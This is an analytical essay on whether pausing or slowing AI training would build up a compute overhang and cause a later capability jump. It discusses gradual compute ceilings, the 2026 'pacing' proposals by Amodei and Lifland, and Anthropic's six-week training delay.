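Past technologies don't show whether pausing AI training would build up an overhang. Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, looked for cases of rapid catch-up after a pause because, if it were certain, it might be better not to pause. He found no good example in other technologies, but a reader of AI Impacts suggested a reason why AI might be different. Many technologies improve only when people work on them directly, so little changes during a pause. AI may be limited by compute, which would keep getting cheaper because chips have other uses.

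### How the pause would end

A surplus causes a jump only if developers can suddenly use it. Stein-Perlman lists several ways this could happen. A law could expire, a court could strike it down, or a government could repeal it because a rival country had caught up. Developers could also evade the rules, which is easier when the limit is low because inspectors would find it much harder to watch every training run above 10²⁰ FLOP than every run above 10²⁶.

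The risk is greatest if one country pauses alone. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A two-year American pause could use up that lead, and the government would then face pressure to lift every restriction at once.

A ceiling that rises gradually would avoid a sudden jump if governments kept to it. Suppose a two-year pause leaves developers with 25 times as much computing power as their last permitted run used, and the available computing power keeps growing fivefold a year. If the ceiling on the largest run rises tenfold a year, it gains on the available computing power by a factor of two each year and catches up in log₂ 25, or about 4.6, years. Training would grow faster than normal during those years, which is Belrose's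 objection to relying on a gradual end, but no single step would release the whole surplus. If the ceiling rose only fivefold a year, training would never catch up.

A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* agrees with Belrose that a temporary stop followed by the removal of all limits would make a sudden jump more likely. They disagree about whether a pause would have to end that way. Belrose doubts that governments could follow a carefully planned schedule once the issue became a political fight. Someone who trusts governments to do so has much less reason to fear an overhang.

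### Whether the time is worth a jump

Even a pause that ends in a jump in AI capabilities could be worthwhile if people used the time well. During a two-year pause, researchers would have more time to study existing models, but they would not get the series of new ones that two years of steady progress would provide. Stein-Perlman expects time to be more valuable when models are close to being very dangerous, because researchers will then have better models to study and know more about the dangers they face. A pause now could therefore lose more valuable time than it gains if it causes a rush through that later period.

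*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes a similar case against early delay and says that a moratorium on large training runs directly enlarges the overhang. But it accepts that the benefits of a later arrival could outweigh those of a smoother one. This argument for delay is stronger when the jump is smaller. In the case where algorithms improve at half speed, society gets 13 extra months before a given level of AI arrives but faces one jump of less than a year.

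### The pacing proposals of 2026

In 2026, people again debated slowing AI, this time under the name "pacing". According to The AI Daily Brief, more than 1,100 people, many of them staff at leading AI companies, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which argued that the world lacked the tools to deliberately control the speed of AI development.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, supported slowing down but not halting training. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. By September 2026, he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His reasoning is close to Stein-Perlman's point about when time is most valuable, and he objected to the 2023 pause for that reason rather than because of surplus hardware.

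In November, Amodei still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can, in his view, build it safely.

He suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model is allowed to help improve future frontier models. He also wanted a power to block training or deployment at certain capability levels unless safety had improved enough. Neither measure by itself stops a company from buying chips. A waiting period leaves only a small backlog, because each model becomes available for research within months, but a long block on training could leave a much larger one.

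Amodei's proposals on chips would restrict China's access to advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. TheZvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* lists Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security as bills he supports. Such restrictions could give American companies more time to slow down before a rival caught up, but they don't limit those companies' own stockpiles.

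In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project would go further, pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. He prefers caps on the compute companies use for AI research to rules based on a model's capabilities. Such a cap would slow the search for algorithms as well as large training runs, so less unused progress would build up. But if companies could keep buying chips for other purposes, the cap would have to rise gradually to prevent a jump.

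### What the short pauses can tell us

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in 2026. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic's temporary changes were a good first step, but the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing rather than one-off decisions.

In November Anthropic announced a longer delay. According to WPXI, it postponed the initial training of its newest model by at least six weeks, until January, and said it would wait longer if safety work had not progressed enough. Smaller-scale work continued, and Amodei said this would recover some of the lost time but far from all of it, according to the Russian magazine Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*.

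Lifland expects much more of the lost time to be recovered. His group's model predicts that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. If he is right, almost all of the delay is made up because research continues while the large run waits. Amodei may instead be describing how much time Anthropic loses relative to its competitors. Neither estimate is based on observing what happened after training resumed.

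The same model gives a very different result for waiting periods. If every improved AI system had to wait 60 to 90 days before helping with AI research, full automation of that research would come about two months later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work three and a half to five months later. The second delay is longer than the waiting period because each late improvement also delays the next. Whether developers catch up after a pause may therefore depend more on whether research continues during it than on how long it lasts.

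Six weeks is too short to test this well. At fivefold annual growth, the largest run would normally become only about 20 per cent bigger in that time, and a gain of that size would be hard to distinguish from the usual differences between models. WPXI reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even an unusually large improvement after January could come from that acceleration rather than from catching up.
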